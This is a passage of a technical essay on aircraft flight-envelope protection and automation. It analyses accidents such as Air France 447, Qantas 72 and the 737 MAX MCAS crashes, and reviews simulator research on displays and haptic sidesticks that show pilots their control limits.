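FLYING's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* reports that a crew member tried to reset the system by pulling a circuit breaker, which was outside the recommended procedures. This disconnected the autopilot and put the aircraft into alternate law. The rudder moved 2 degrees to the left, and the aircraft rolled to a bank of 54 degrees, according to AeroInside. Nobody made a correcting input for nine seconds.

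In normal law a centred stick commands zero roll rate, so the computers would have resisted the roll, and nine seconds without input might have done little harm. In alternate law the same delay left the first officer with a steeply banked aircraft. The captain told him to "pull down", and he pulled back. The aircraft climbed and stalled, and the two pilots made conflicting stick inputs until it crashed.

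The captain had 4,687 hours on the type and had practised stall recovery in alternate law in a simulator during his conversion course, but he still did not take over effectively. The accident is weaker evidence than flight 447 about the reversion itself, because the reversion coincided with a sharp roll and an ambiguous command. The crew member who pulled the breaker was trying to fix the rudder system and may not have expected to lose the protections.

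### American Eagle flight 4184

On 31 October 1994 an ATR 72, a twin-engined turboprop, crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board. It had conventional controls and did not switch between control laws. The aircraft was flying on autopilot in icing conditions when it began to roll.

*In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (NTSB, 1996) traced the accident to the ailerons. Air flowing over an aileron normally pushes it back towards neutral. A ridge of ice had formed behind the inflatable boots that clear ice from the front of the wing, and it disturbed the airflow ahead of the ailerons. This reversed the force, which pulled the ailerons away from neutral. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft rolled rapidly.

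The NTSB found that holding the wings level at the start of the reversal required 60 pounds of force on the control wheel. The pilots therefore still had some control, but only if they immediately applied a large and unfamiliar force. According to *AT73, en-route, Roselawn IN USA, 1994*, a summary of the investigation, the crew's training had not covered such a recovery, and the crew did not know that the icing exceeded the conditions for which regulators had certified the aircraft.

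American and French investigators disagreed about how much the crew could have known. The journalist Graham Warwick reported the NTSB's view that the flight manual could have prevented the accident by explicitly warning of the aileron reversal, sudden autopilot disconnection and high, unstable wheel forces that another crew had experienced at Mosinee, Wisconsin. The BEA replied that crews had already received warnings that ice could make the autopilot disconnect and the aircraft roll, and that company policy was to leave such conditions.

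But the BEA also accepted that nobody, including the manufacturer and both countries' regulators, had anticipated the mechanism. The crew could have known that severe ice was dangerous and that the autopilot might disconnect, but they had no way to know how much roll control would remain or how hard they would have to push. The NTSB revised its statement of cause in 2002 after petitions from the French side. The new wording, quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident ATR 72-212 N401AM, Monday 31 October 1994*, still includes the aircraft's susceptibility to this loss of control and the crew's inability to recover.

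Ackerman's team accurately says that the automation in this accident handed back control without showing the limits of safe control in ice. No designer could have programmed a display to show those limits, because nobody had discovered them yet. Flying by hand might have given the pilots some feel for the change, but perhaps little warning, since the NTSB called the reversal "sudden and unexpected".

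### Learning by practice near the limit

Bainbridge expected operators who had long supervised an automatic controller to have trouble taking over, because operators learn a process only through use and feedback. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, especially the sense of how large an input to make and when. An operator who has lost that sense may make the process oscillate, and then cannot easily tell whether the strange behaviour comes from a fault or from their own corrections.

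The first half-minute of the flight 447 emergency looks much like this. The pilot flying moved the stick from side to side, almost to its stops, which sustained the rolling he was trying to prevent. Neither co-pilot had been trained in flight to fly by hand at high altitude, so they may never have had the skill to lose. Bainbridge also foresaw this, noting a concern that the first automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

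Simulator practice had not prepared the crew for the conditions on flight 447. All three pilots had done an exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but at low altitude and without the many messages that appeared on the flight. The co-pilots had practised approaches to the stall when they qualified on the A320, in 1998 and 2004, but at about 10,000 feet, where the margin is wider, and they knew that the warning was coming.

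*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) supports the concern about predictable training. In the experiment, 18 airline pilots faced events from their regular training, including a stall. They responded appropriately and much alike when the events came in the usual way, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the same events came unexpectedly. The study suggests that pilots can learn a response without learning to recognise when it is needed.

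Regulators have since required more practice. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and upsets, and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. European rules also require new airline pilots to complete at least three hours of upset training in a real aeroplane. These rules address pilots' lack of exposure, but an exercise won't surprise them if the instructor announces it first.

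Simulators are also limited by their mathematical models. BEA could simulate flight 447's motion only until about three seconds after the continuous stall warning began, because the model was valid only within the envelope explored in test flights. Airbus later flew special tests to learn more about buffeting at high angles of attack. Bainbridge had pointed out that nobody can simulate unknown faults, and that a system's behaviour may be unknown even in predictable ones. She recommended teaching general strategies for such cases. For a stall, the strategy is to lower the nose to reduce the angle of attack, even if the pilot does not understand why the aircraft stalled.

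### Why explanation alone may not help

The record of flight 447 gives reasons to doubt that better explanations would fix operators' poor understanding of a protection. Air France's manual already had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, with real cases, and the airline had given pilots information about earlier airspeed failures. Some of the co-pilots' instruction was also misleading, because it linked buffeting to overspeed as well as to the stall. On the A330, buffeting occurs only near the stall.

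Research on drivers supports the same conclusion. *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013) reports a simulator study of 51 participants using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front but cannot handle every situation. One group read a correct description of the system, another read one that left out its problems, and a third read one that included problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove with the same system three times over six weeks.

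As the drivers gained experience, the groups' understanding moved closer to the correct description. But drivers tended to forget problems they had read about but never encountered. Explanation was still useful, because trust grew among drivers given the correct description but fell among those who encountered problems nobody had mentioned.

This is especially a problem with rare failures. An airline can tell a pilot that alternate law removes the stall protection, but years of flying in normal law will not refresh that knowledge. The size of the effect may differ between drivers in a simulator and airline pilots, who take regular refresher courses. The simulator result still favours giving operators repeated experience of a lost protection over adding to the manual.

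### Separating the explanations

The crew of flight 447, or at least one of them, probably knew that the aircraft had reverted to alternate law, without working out what this meant for the next pull on the stick. The pilot monitoring mentioned alternate law 35 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, and 12 of the 13 comparison flights landed safely in that law, so a hidden mode change does not explain the accident well. The loss of protection still mattered, because in working normal law even a full pull on the stick would not have stalled the aircraft.

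The stall warning began to stop and start only after the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees, so the interruptions cannot have caused the stall. They may have prevented a recovery, although BEA doubted that recovery was still possible by the time the captain could have diagnosed the problem. The absence of a clear airspeed message and the flight director's climb commands both preceded the stall, so they could have contributed to it. Other crews also lacked a clear message and did not crash, so poor information made the accident more likely but not inevitable.

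Startle, the brief disruption that follows a sudden shock, explains the pilot's first hard pull. BEA found that reaction fairly easy to understand but could not explain in the same way why he kept the nose up. The TAM pilots reacted just as violently, then responded correctly to the stall warning. Weak manual flying skill explains the rolling on flight 447 better than it explains the climb, because the aircraft needed hardly any pitch input.

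The evidence cannot show whether the pilot flying had never properly learned how quickly a climb at that altitude uses up the margin, or had learned it but could not recall it under stress. Both would leave the same trace on a flight recorder. Casner's experiment shows that surprise can make pilots worse at responses they have practised, which makes the second explanation credible. The first problem calls for practice at high altitude, and the second for practice with unannounced failures.

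## What happens when the limiter's boundary is wrong

On Air France 447, the flight computers rejected their airspeed data and withdrew the stall protection. Computers can also accept wrong data, which makes a working protection act at the wrong point.

Suppose a sensor adds an error e to the true angle of attack α. A limiter that should act at an angle L then acts when α + e = L, which is at a true angle of

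α = L − e

If the limiter's threshold is 14 degrees, a sensor that reads 5 degrees too low lets the aircraft reach 19 degrees before the limiter acts, which may be beyond the stall. The built-in buffer is gone, similar to what happened with the crane in the wind. A sensor that reads 21 degrees too high makes the limiter act at −7 degrees, and therefore throughout normal flight. The buffer remains, but the limiter overrides a pilot who has plenty of margin.

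The boundary can also be wrong when every sensor is accurate, if the designers' rule does not suit the situation. A mild example occurred on the Hudson River.

### The last 50 feet of US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost almost all its thrust. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) reconstructs the glide and the landing on the Hudson River, which all 155 people on board survived. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator, within seconds, even though the crew never reached that checklist step. This kept the aircraft in normal law, with stall protection working.

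The captain thought he was flying safely above the lowest speed that crews normally select, about 1.23 times the stalling speed. In the last 200 feet, he was 15 to 19 knots below that minimum. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but it has lower priority than the ground proximity warnings, which sounded 15 times between 300 feet and touchdown. The coloured strips on the airspeed scale still showed that his speed was low, but his attention had narrowed to the flight path.

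The pilot began pulling the stick back at about 100 feet, and it reached the rear stop two seconds before touchdown. In steady flight, that position commands alpha-max, which was 17.5 degrees at his flap setting. The aircraft hit the water at an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees, leaving about 3.5 degrees unused. That angle was below even alpha-prot, which was then 15.5 degrees.

An aircraft held at a constant angle of attack tends to enter a phugoid, a slow oscillation in which it climbs and loses speed, then descends and regains it. Airbus explained to the investigators that, to damp this oscillation, the protection commands a smaller angle than the pilot requests with the stick whenever the speed is falling or the nose is rising. Both happen in a flare, the nose-up movement that slows an aircraft's descent just before landing.

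A standard approximation for the period of a phugoid is √2 πV/g, which gives about 29 seconds at the touchdown speed of 125 knots. The control law was therefore damping an oscillation that would have taken half a minute, and the damping began to weaken the captain's commands seven seconds before the aircraft hit the water.

It is harder to say how much this mattered. The aircraft was descending at 12.5 feet per second when it hit the water. An extra 10 per cent of lift, held for one second, would have slowed the descent by about 3 feet per second, so the unused angle could have softened the impact. But the nose takes time to rise, and part of the shortfall may be due to how late the stick reached its stop.

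The NTSB put more weight on the low airspeed, which had left the aircraft little energy for the flare. Its simulator trials support this. Pilots who knew what to expect tried to touch down on a path 0.5 degrees below horizontal, but in 11 of 12 runs the path was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees below, compared with 3.4 on the real flight. The exception was an Airbus test pilot, who came in fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and let the aircraft slow down.

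The case for the protection is also strong. It let a captain who was flying too slowly, with his attention elsewhere, pull the stick fully back without stalling, as one would expect from Lauber's argument for hard limits. A stall at 50 feet would probably have been much worse than a weakened flare. The NTSB wrote that the aircraft gave its maximum performance at that moment, which is consistent with the unused 3.5 degrees only if "maximum" means the most the control law would allow.

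Airbus' training did not cover these features, and the FAA's review of the accident, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, states that the pilots did not know about the effect. The NTSB had recommended ground-school lessons. In August 2013 the FAA went further and told its inspectors to make sure that both ground and flight training covered the effects of envelope protection in normal, abnormal and emergency operations.

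Knowing about the damping would hardly have helped the captain in the last seven seconds. It might have helped a minute or two earlier, by giving him another reason to keep the speed up and stay out of the protection mode until the flare.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false values. *In-flight upset* (2011), by Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, explains that the unit was probably labelling the value of one quantity as another, so the flight computers could receive an unrelated number as the angle of attack.

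The computers normally averaged the angles of attack from units 1 and 2 and compared them with the third. If either angle differed greatly from the other two, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with a single spike, but not with spikes that came 1.2 seconds apart. If the true angle is 2 degrees and a spike reads 50, for example, the average is 26 degrees, far beyond the angle at which the wing stalls. On flight 72 the computers responded to such spikes by pushing the nose down.

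The command lasted less than two seconds. It threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

The crew had two minutes of warning that something was wrong, but nothing indicated a problem with the flight controls. The autopilot disconnected, fault messages accumulated, and brief stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly. The captain noticed that the speed and height on his display were fluctuating while the other displays were steady, so he flew by those instead. This was correct, but he had no indication that the flight computers were still using the bad data.

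When the nose dropped, the pilot immediately pulled back on the stick. According to the ATSB, the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, and it lost 690 feet before returning to its cruising height. It had been nowhere near a stall. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and again the stick had no effect at first. The designers had made an error that the pilot could not correct in flight, as Rogers had warned about hard limits.

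Afterwards, the crew were still unsure which protections remained. A message on the warning screen indicated alternate law, but the automatic trim had stopped working, so they thought they were in direct law. They also expected further dives, so they diverted to the nearest suitable airport.

Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any single unit could no longer affect it, and gave crews a procedure for the air data fault. The fault is known to have occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, and only flight 72 pitched down. One of the other two cases happened two years before flight 72, when there was no procedure, so this record cannot show how much the procedure helps.

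The redesign still works only if no more than one unit is wrong. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar angles as it climbed out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and the stall protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew held it level by pulling on the stick, but to regain normal handling they had to remove the protection by switching off an air data unit, which made the flight controls revert to alternate law.

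### MCAS and the 737 MAX accidents

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward. At large angles of attack, the engine casings produce lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, so the pilot needs less additional pull to raise the nose further. Certification rules require the pull needed to raise the nose to keep increasing as the aircraft approaches a stall.

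Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and its original version used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. Boeing regarded it as a background function that pilots would rarely encounter, and expected them to treat a malfunction as an ordinary runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a procedure. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. Because of this deception, the FAA had left MCAS out of its training requirements.

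On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A replacement angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15.

#### How its authority accumulated

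Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. Boeing had planned a maximum of 0.6 degrees, but raised the limit when it extended MCAS to lower speeds. If the pilot used the electric trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped and reset. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, it could act again if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack.

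No limit applied to the total. If the pilot restores rᵢ degrees after activation i, and each activation runs to its full length, the stabiliser has moved after n activations by

Σ (2.5 − rᵢ)

until it reaches its mechanical stop. A pilot who restores 1.5 degrees each time therefore loses 1 degree per cycle. Using the trim switches also reset MCAS for another activation, so each partial correction gave it a fresh 2.5 degrees to use.

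The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report (2019) gives the stabiliser's position in units of roughly one degree, where a lower number means more nose-down trim.

| Event on the Ethiopian flight | Stabiliser position afterwards |
|---|---|
| Before MCAS acts | 4.6 |
| First activation | 2.1 |
| Pilot trims nose up | 2.4 |
| Second activation | 0.4 |
| Pilots trim nose up | 2.3 |
| Electric trim off; third MCAS command has no effect | about 2.1 to 2.3 |
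| Electric trim on again; pilots trim briefly | 2.3 |
| Final activation | 1.0 |

The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and kept the aircraft roughly level. He then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter, and the stabiliser moved steadily towards its stop.

In both accidents the true angle of attack left ample margin above the stall, but the pilots were losing control authority. The further the stabiliser moves nose-down, the more elevator the pilot needs just to stay level, and the less is left to raise the nose. The position of the trim wheel showed this change, but the crews were also dealing with a stick shaker and disagreeing airspeeds. The 737 also trims itself at times in normal manual flight, so a turning wheel did not necessarily mean a fault.

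#### How it differed from an envelope limiter

A conventional angle-of-attack limiter holds the aircraft at a boundary and stops intervening when the pilot moves back from it. MCAS moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount instead of holding a set angle of attack, and with a false reading it repeated the movement regardless of how far the stabiliser had already moved. Boeing designed it to make the controls feel right near the stall, not as stall protection in the Airbus sense.

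MCAS on the 737 MAX trimmed the nose down on its own, whereas the A320's protection reduces the pilot's command. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupts automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this cutout for MCAS because the system had to work while the pilot was pulling, so pulling back, the instinctive response to a dropping nose, did not stop it.

MCAS was nominally a soft limit, because pilots could trim against it or turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches. But the switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to trim by turning a wheel by hand. At high speed, with the stabiliser far out of position, turning the wheel can take more force than a pilot can apply. The Ethiopian crew had left the engines near take-off thrust and were flying above the aircraft's maximum operating speed.

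### The changes to the 737 MAX since 2020

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each period of high angle of attack, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The manuals now describe MCAS, and pilots had to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft again.

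Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which of them is wrong. The US Congress therefore required a further safeguard, a "synthetic" angle of attack, meaning one that computers estimate from other measurements. In steady air with the wings level, for example, the angle of attack is approximately

α ≈ θ − γ

where θ is the angle of the nose above the horizon and γ the angle of the flight path. An aircraft climbing at 3 degrees with its nose 5 degrees up has an angle of attack of about 2. For the Ethiopian aircraft's 74.5 degrees to be correct while it was climbing, its nose would have had to point almost straight up. Vertical gusts make this simple estimate less accurate, but they could not explain an error of that size.

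An FAA notice in the Federal Register (2025) sets out the timetable for requiring two features that Boeing proposed for the 737-10, the largest model: an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way for crews to shut off stall and overspeed alerts. One year after certifying the 737-10, the FAA must stop issuing original airworthiness certificates to any 737 MAX whose design lacks these features or their equivalents. Three years after that certification, no 737 MAX without them may fly. A separate FAA notice to operators confirms that the law covers every model in the family.

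Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) says the new system makes false air data less likely and greatly shortens the checklist for a sensor failure. The 737-10's flight tests covered the system and ended in July 2026 after 976 flights, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026).

The FAA (2026) certified the smaller 737-7 on 3 August 2026, after a review that included human factors and crew alerting. CAPA's *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7* (2026) lists updated flight control software and crew alerts among the changes the agency required.

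### Which remedies improve the operator's understanding

| Remedy | Example | Effect on the limiter | Effect on the operator's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-checked sensors | New A330 algorithm; two-sensor MCAS | Fewer false activations | None, unless a disagreement triggers an alert |
| Bounded authority | Revised MCAS | A false activation does less harm | Gives the pilot one simple rule to rely on |
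| Disclosure | MCAS in the manuals | None | The operator knows it exists and what it can do |
| Training | Simulator sessions on MCAS; lessons on alpha protection | None | The operator can recognise it in action |
| Means of disconnection | Cut-out switches; switching off an air data unit | The operator can remove a faulty limiter | Little, and the operator must diagnose the fault first |

Cross-checking probably prevents the most accidents, but it doesn't add to what the operator knows. It may even make operators less prepared, because fewer of them experience a fault as it becomes rarer. Before Airbus changed the algorithm, the A330 and A340 had already flown 28 million hours with only one false pitch-down of the kind that occurred on flight 72. A pilot with a 20,000-hour career would have had about a 1 in 1,400 chance of meeting one. Pilots can't rely on experience to learn about such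 a fault, and a training course has room for only a few faults this rare.

The evidence is mixed on whether telling pilots about MCAS helped them respond when it activated wrongly. The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They had never heard of MCAS, but they used the cut-out switches and landed safely, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The next day's crew, equally uninformed, did not use the switches. By the time of the Ethiopian accident, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how to respond. That crew used the switches but later restored the electric trim, probably because they could not move the trim wheel by hand.

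The three flights suggest that knowing about a limiter is neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving its failure. Three flights are too few to settle the question, and they differed in speed, crew and the size of the sensor error. The NTSB and the BEA also objected that Ethiopia's investigators, in their final report on the last flight, paid too little attention to the crew's handling of the aircraft.

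Disclosure can also improve fault reports. After landing, the first Lion Air crew reported the faulty airspeed and altitude readings, but not the stick shaker or their use of the cut-out switches. A crew that knew about MCAS might have recognised the trim movements as a malfunction of a particular system and reported them, which would have given the engineers and the next crew a better chance of dealing with the fault.

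Mentioning MCAS in the manual would have been of little use without explaining that it could act repeatedly, that pulling the column would not stop it, and that a brief trim input would delay it by only five seconds. When Boeing argued that the runaway procedure was enough, it assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway. In a typical runaway the stabiliser keeps moving, but MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed, then started again.

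Limiting an automated system's authority reduces how much the operator has to understand. A pilot who knows that pulling on the column will always overcome MCAS does not need to work out which sensor has failed before acting. But such simple rules may not always hold. On Flight 1549, the rule that full back stick gives the maximum angle of attack was not quite true in the flare.

The new means of shutting off stall alerts on the 737 MAX carries a similar risk. Both accident crews flew with a false stall warning that they could not easily silence, and turning it off would have left them more attention for the trim. But a crew that wrongly decides a stall warning is false could silence a real one, and the co-pilots of Air France 447 never acknowledged their real warning. The synthetic angle of attack should make that mistake less likely if it gives crews information they can use to check the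 warning independently, as well as correcting the data inside the computers.

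## Whether showing or feeling the limit improves understanding

Making a limiter more reliable does little to show pilots their margin. Other researchers have displayed the limits on the pilot's instruments or built control sticks that let the pilot feel them, in line with Norman's call for better feedback. They ran most of their tests in flight simulators and looked for several different benefits.

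| Possible benefit | How researchers measured it | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The operator likes the device | Preferences and usefulness ratings | People may prefer whichever version they used last, after the most practice |
| The operator notices the limiter acting | Remarks and questionnaires after a run | The operator may notice a strange response without connecting it to the limiter |
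| The operator can estimate the margin | Asking whether the operator learned more about the limits | A confident operator may be wrong |
| The operator acts more safely | Time spent beyond the limit, height lost | The operator may follow a cue without understanding it |

### Limits shown in terms of the pilot's own input

Ackerman and colleagues, engineers at the University of Illinois and NASA, started from a problem in their own simulator. In severe windshear, the protection pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. The pilot, who had only conventional instruments, did not know that the protection had intervened and felt he had "lost control".

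The display they designed in response has two parts. The first adds yellow marks to the main flight instruments to show limits on speed, angle of attack, pitch, bank, load factor and sideslip. Each scale has a cautious inner boundary and an outer one, which the designers call the soft and hard limits. The pilot can cross the soft limit freely, but the computers prevent the aircraft from crossing the hard limit. Both limits move as flight conditions change.

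The second part is a square beside the instruments that represents every position of the control column and wheel. A blue dot shows what the pilot is commanding, and a green dot shows what the computers are sending to the aircraft. A light grey area marks the commands the computers will accept. As the aircraft nears a limit, this area shrinks, sometimes to a single point. If the pilot's command falls outside the grey area, the two dots separate.

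The instruments alone would not show the pilot that the computers had reduced a command. Suppose the aircraft is banked at 30 degrees and the pilot pulls and rolls hard. The computers predict that this command would take the aircraft past a limit, so they reduce it at once, while every instrument still shows a value within limits. Without the square, the pilot would see only that the aircraft was responding less than expected.

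In the clipping model given earlier, the blue dot is the command c, and the green dot is the smaller of c and the limit L. The display therefore shows when the limiter is acting and by how much, but not how the aircraft would behave beyond L. The designers describe the grey area as available control authority, by which they mean how far the stick can move before the limiter acts, not how far the control surfaces are from their stops.

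Kirlik, Ackerman and colleagues (2015), in *Inverting the Human/Automation Equation to Support Situation Awareness*, set out a plan for testing the display. Flying students and instructors with at least a private licence would each fly ten windshear scenarios of about two minutes in three configurations:

- ordinary instruments without protection
- the new display without protection
- the new display with protection

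The researchers would record how often pilots exceeded the limits, how far they strayed from the flight path and where they looked. They expected the third configuration to give the best results.

This plan omits ordinary instruments with protection, the combination in which the earlier pilot felt he had lost control. The comparison can therefore show whether the display helps a pilot who has no protection, and whether adding protection to the display helps further, but not whether the display helps pilots recognise that a limiter is overriding them, which is why the display was built.

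Van Baelen and colleagues cite the group's journal article, *Automation Situation Awareness Display for a Flight Envelope Protection System* (Trujillo, Kirlik and colleagues, 2017), as showing that displaying the limits reduces the risk of exceeding them. This is evidence of safer flying, but pilots could fly more safely by following the marks without understanding the protection any better.

### Airline crews and limits that change in flight

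The speed limits on an ordinary airliner's display come from stored tables and depend mainly on the flap setting. NASA tested a system that instead estimated the aircraft's lift and drag from its sensors during the flight and recalculated the limits. The recalculation took about two seconds on a laptop. *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness*, by Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues, describes the test.

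The system showed limits on speed, climb rate, pitch and bank. The bank limit shows why recalculation matters. In level flight at speed V, with a stalling speed of V_s, the steepest bank the wing can sustain satisfies

cos φ_max = (V_s / V)²

At 1.3 times the normal stalling speed, the bank angle at which the aircraft stalls (φ_max) is about 54 degrees. If ice removes 30 per cent of the wing's maximum lift, φ_max falls to about 32 degrees. Airliners normally bank up to 35 degrees, so an ordinary turn could stall the aircraft, and a display based on stored tables would not show the change.

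Ten two-pilot airline crews flew difficult approaches in a full-motion simulator with and without the new displays. The pilots averaged 14,700 flying hours, and half the crews used the new displays first. In one scenario, ice had built up on the wings, and crews received a caution message about it with or without the new displays.

With ordinary displays, six of the ten crews went past the recalculated limits without knowing it. Those limits included a buffer of 2 degrees of angle of attack, so crossing them did not necessarily mean a stall. With the new displays, crews kept significantly larger margins and extended the flaps at higher speeds. Crews knew about the ice in both conditions, so the improvement probably came from seeing how much margin the ice had removed.

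The crews were also testing a display of the aircraft's predicted path and alerts based on that path, so the limit markings may not account for all of the benefit. The calculation assumed that the stalling angle was known, so the new display could also overstate the margin if ice lowered that angle.

The second scenario was a harder test of understanding. The stabiliser was far out of position and was pushing the nose up. Holding the nose down took more than 14 of the elevator's 15 degrees of movement, leaving less than one degree. The crew then had to abandon the landing and climb away, which pushes the nose up further. The new display showed the shortage of elevator movement as lower limits on speed and climb rate.

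Only a few pilots worked out why those limits had become stricter, and one crew thought a software error had caused them. The researchers had not explained the scenario beforehand, to test whether the display was intuitive. On average, the crews climbed less steeply with the new display. Six crews kept a larger elevator margin, three kept a smaller one, and one showed hardly any difference. If the display had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time.

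The converted limits were also an imperfect guide. In some runs the elevator reached its safety limit while speed and climb rate were still within theirs. Lombaerts and colleagues suggest this happened because the calculation assumed steady flight, whereas a climb away from an abandoned landing changes rapidly. A gauge of the remaining elevator movement would have shown the elevator limit more directly. The cockpit already had one in both conditions, but it was on a lower screen, another case of available data that were easy to overlook.

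### Eleven Airbus pilots and a stick that resists

Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands tried to convey the limits through the sidestick. Like the forces on the 777's controls, these cues are ones a pilot can feel while looking elsewhere, and feels in the same hand that has to respond.

Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*, tested the first of three designs on 11 professional Airbus pilots, who averaged about 9,400 flying hours. The stick of the simulated A320 gave four kinds of cue:

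- a single tick when the aircraft entered the region where the protections act
- shaking near the stall
- a stiffer spring in the direction that would bring the aircraft closer to the limit
- a shift in the stick's rest position when centring it would not bring the aircraft back

Each pilot flew an approach with windshear in both normal and alternate law. They also flew one with icing, but only in alternate law, because the simulated control laws did not work properly in the other icing runs. They flew every scenario with and without the cues. The researchers measured height lost, deviation from the approach path, several kinds of safety margin, mental effort and replies to radio calls.

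The cues made no significant difference to any of these measures, but there was one significant interaction. With the cues, pilots in windshear spent more time inside the safe region in normal law but less in alternate law. The paper gives F = 5.82 and p = 0.0037, where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. With 11 pilots, that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.037, so the printed figure may have an extra zero. One result at 0.037 among so many comparisons is weak evidence.

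The pilots' opinions of the cues were much more favourable than the measured results. For windshear, all 11 rated the cues favourably as a source of information about the envelope, and some asked why aircraft did not already have them. But only five of the 11 said their knowledge of the aircraft's limits had increased. For icing, two of ten said it had.

The icing runs showed that giving pilots a correct cue without explaining it can be dangerous. Ice made the stick respond to the high angle of attack at speeds that still looked acceptable on the display, which did not show the angle-of-attack protection in alternate law. The stick cues were based on better information than the display showed, but the pilots could not check them. They tended to feel less in control with the cues than without them.

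### Vibrations that point away from the limit

The pilots had liked the tick best, but they could not always tell from it which way to move the stick. For the second design, the researchers used a sawtooth vibration, whose force rises and falls at different rates so that it feels like a push in one direction. They first found the weakest vibration whose direction people could identify, then tripled its strength for use in the cockpit. A forward push meant the pilot should lower the nose. If the aircraft stayed outside the safe region, the stick repeated the push every second and made it stronger the further outside the aircraft was.

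The researchers also addressed the mismatch between stick and screen. A related Delft project by de Rooij and colleagues had designed a visual display of the limits to go with the stick cues, so that pilots could see why the stick was moving. As in the first experiment on the stick, the data from the display's evaluation varied widely because pilots reached the emergency at different speeds and heights.

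Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues therefore used a more controlled task in *Using Asymmetric Vibrations for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection* (2020). Twenty-four private pilots, averaging 321 flying hours, flew a simulated A320 that could stall along a path of steep climbs and descents. Automatic thrust held the speed until windshear struck. Each pilot flew eight runs. Half the pilots had the vibrations in the first four runs, and the other half had them in the last four.

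All the pilots had the visual display throughout, so the experiment compared the display plus vibrations with the display alone. If there were no difference, it would mean that the vibrations added little for pilots who could already see the limits, but they might still help pilots who cannot.

On average, pilots lost 286 metres of height with the vibrations and 294 without, but the difference was not significant. The margins, mental effort and sense of control did not differ significantly either. Practice had a much larger effect than the vibrations. Both groups improved so much over the first four runs that averages over those runs mostly reflected learning.

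The results for individual runs weakly suggest that the vibrations sped up this learning. Pilots who started with them lost significantly less height in the fourth run than in the first (p < 0.01), while the other group's improvement was not significant (p = 0.08). This does not prove that one group learned faster, because the difference between the two p-values may be due to chance. The difference between the groups in the fourth run was also not significant (p = 0.09). Switching the vibrations off after the fourth run caused no measurable loss of performance.

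Pilots' preferences depended strongly on whether they flew with the vibrations first or last. Eleven of the 12 who had the vibrations last preferred to fly with them, compared with six of the 12 who had them first. Pilots who started with the vibrations also tended to rate the later runs without them as more useful and satisfying. Everyone was flying better by the last four runs, which probably raised their opinion of whichever version they were using then.

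The pilots disagreed about combining touch and vision. One said that the stick indicated the problem and the display showed how much space was left. Another found the vibrations, display and sounds together too much. Only two of the 24 felt even slightly that the stick and display gave conflicting signals, so the new display seems to have fixed that problem from the icing runs. But the experiment had no group with vibrations and no display, so it cannot show whether the combination works better than vibrations alone.

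### Forces that guide the stick

The vibrations did not help pilots the first time they met the windshear, which is when a pilot in a real emergency would need help. The third design guided the stick more actively. As the angle of attack α rose from alpha-prot to alpha-max, the spring resisting a further pull stiffened by a factor of

k = 1 + 2 × (α − α_prot) / (α_max − α_prot)

The resistance doubled halfway through this range and tripled at alpha-max. The stick's rest position also moved forward, so a pilot who relaxed their grip would tend to make the correction that would bring the aircraft back.

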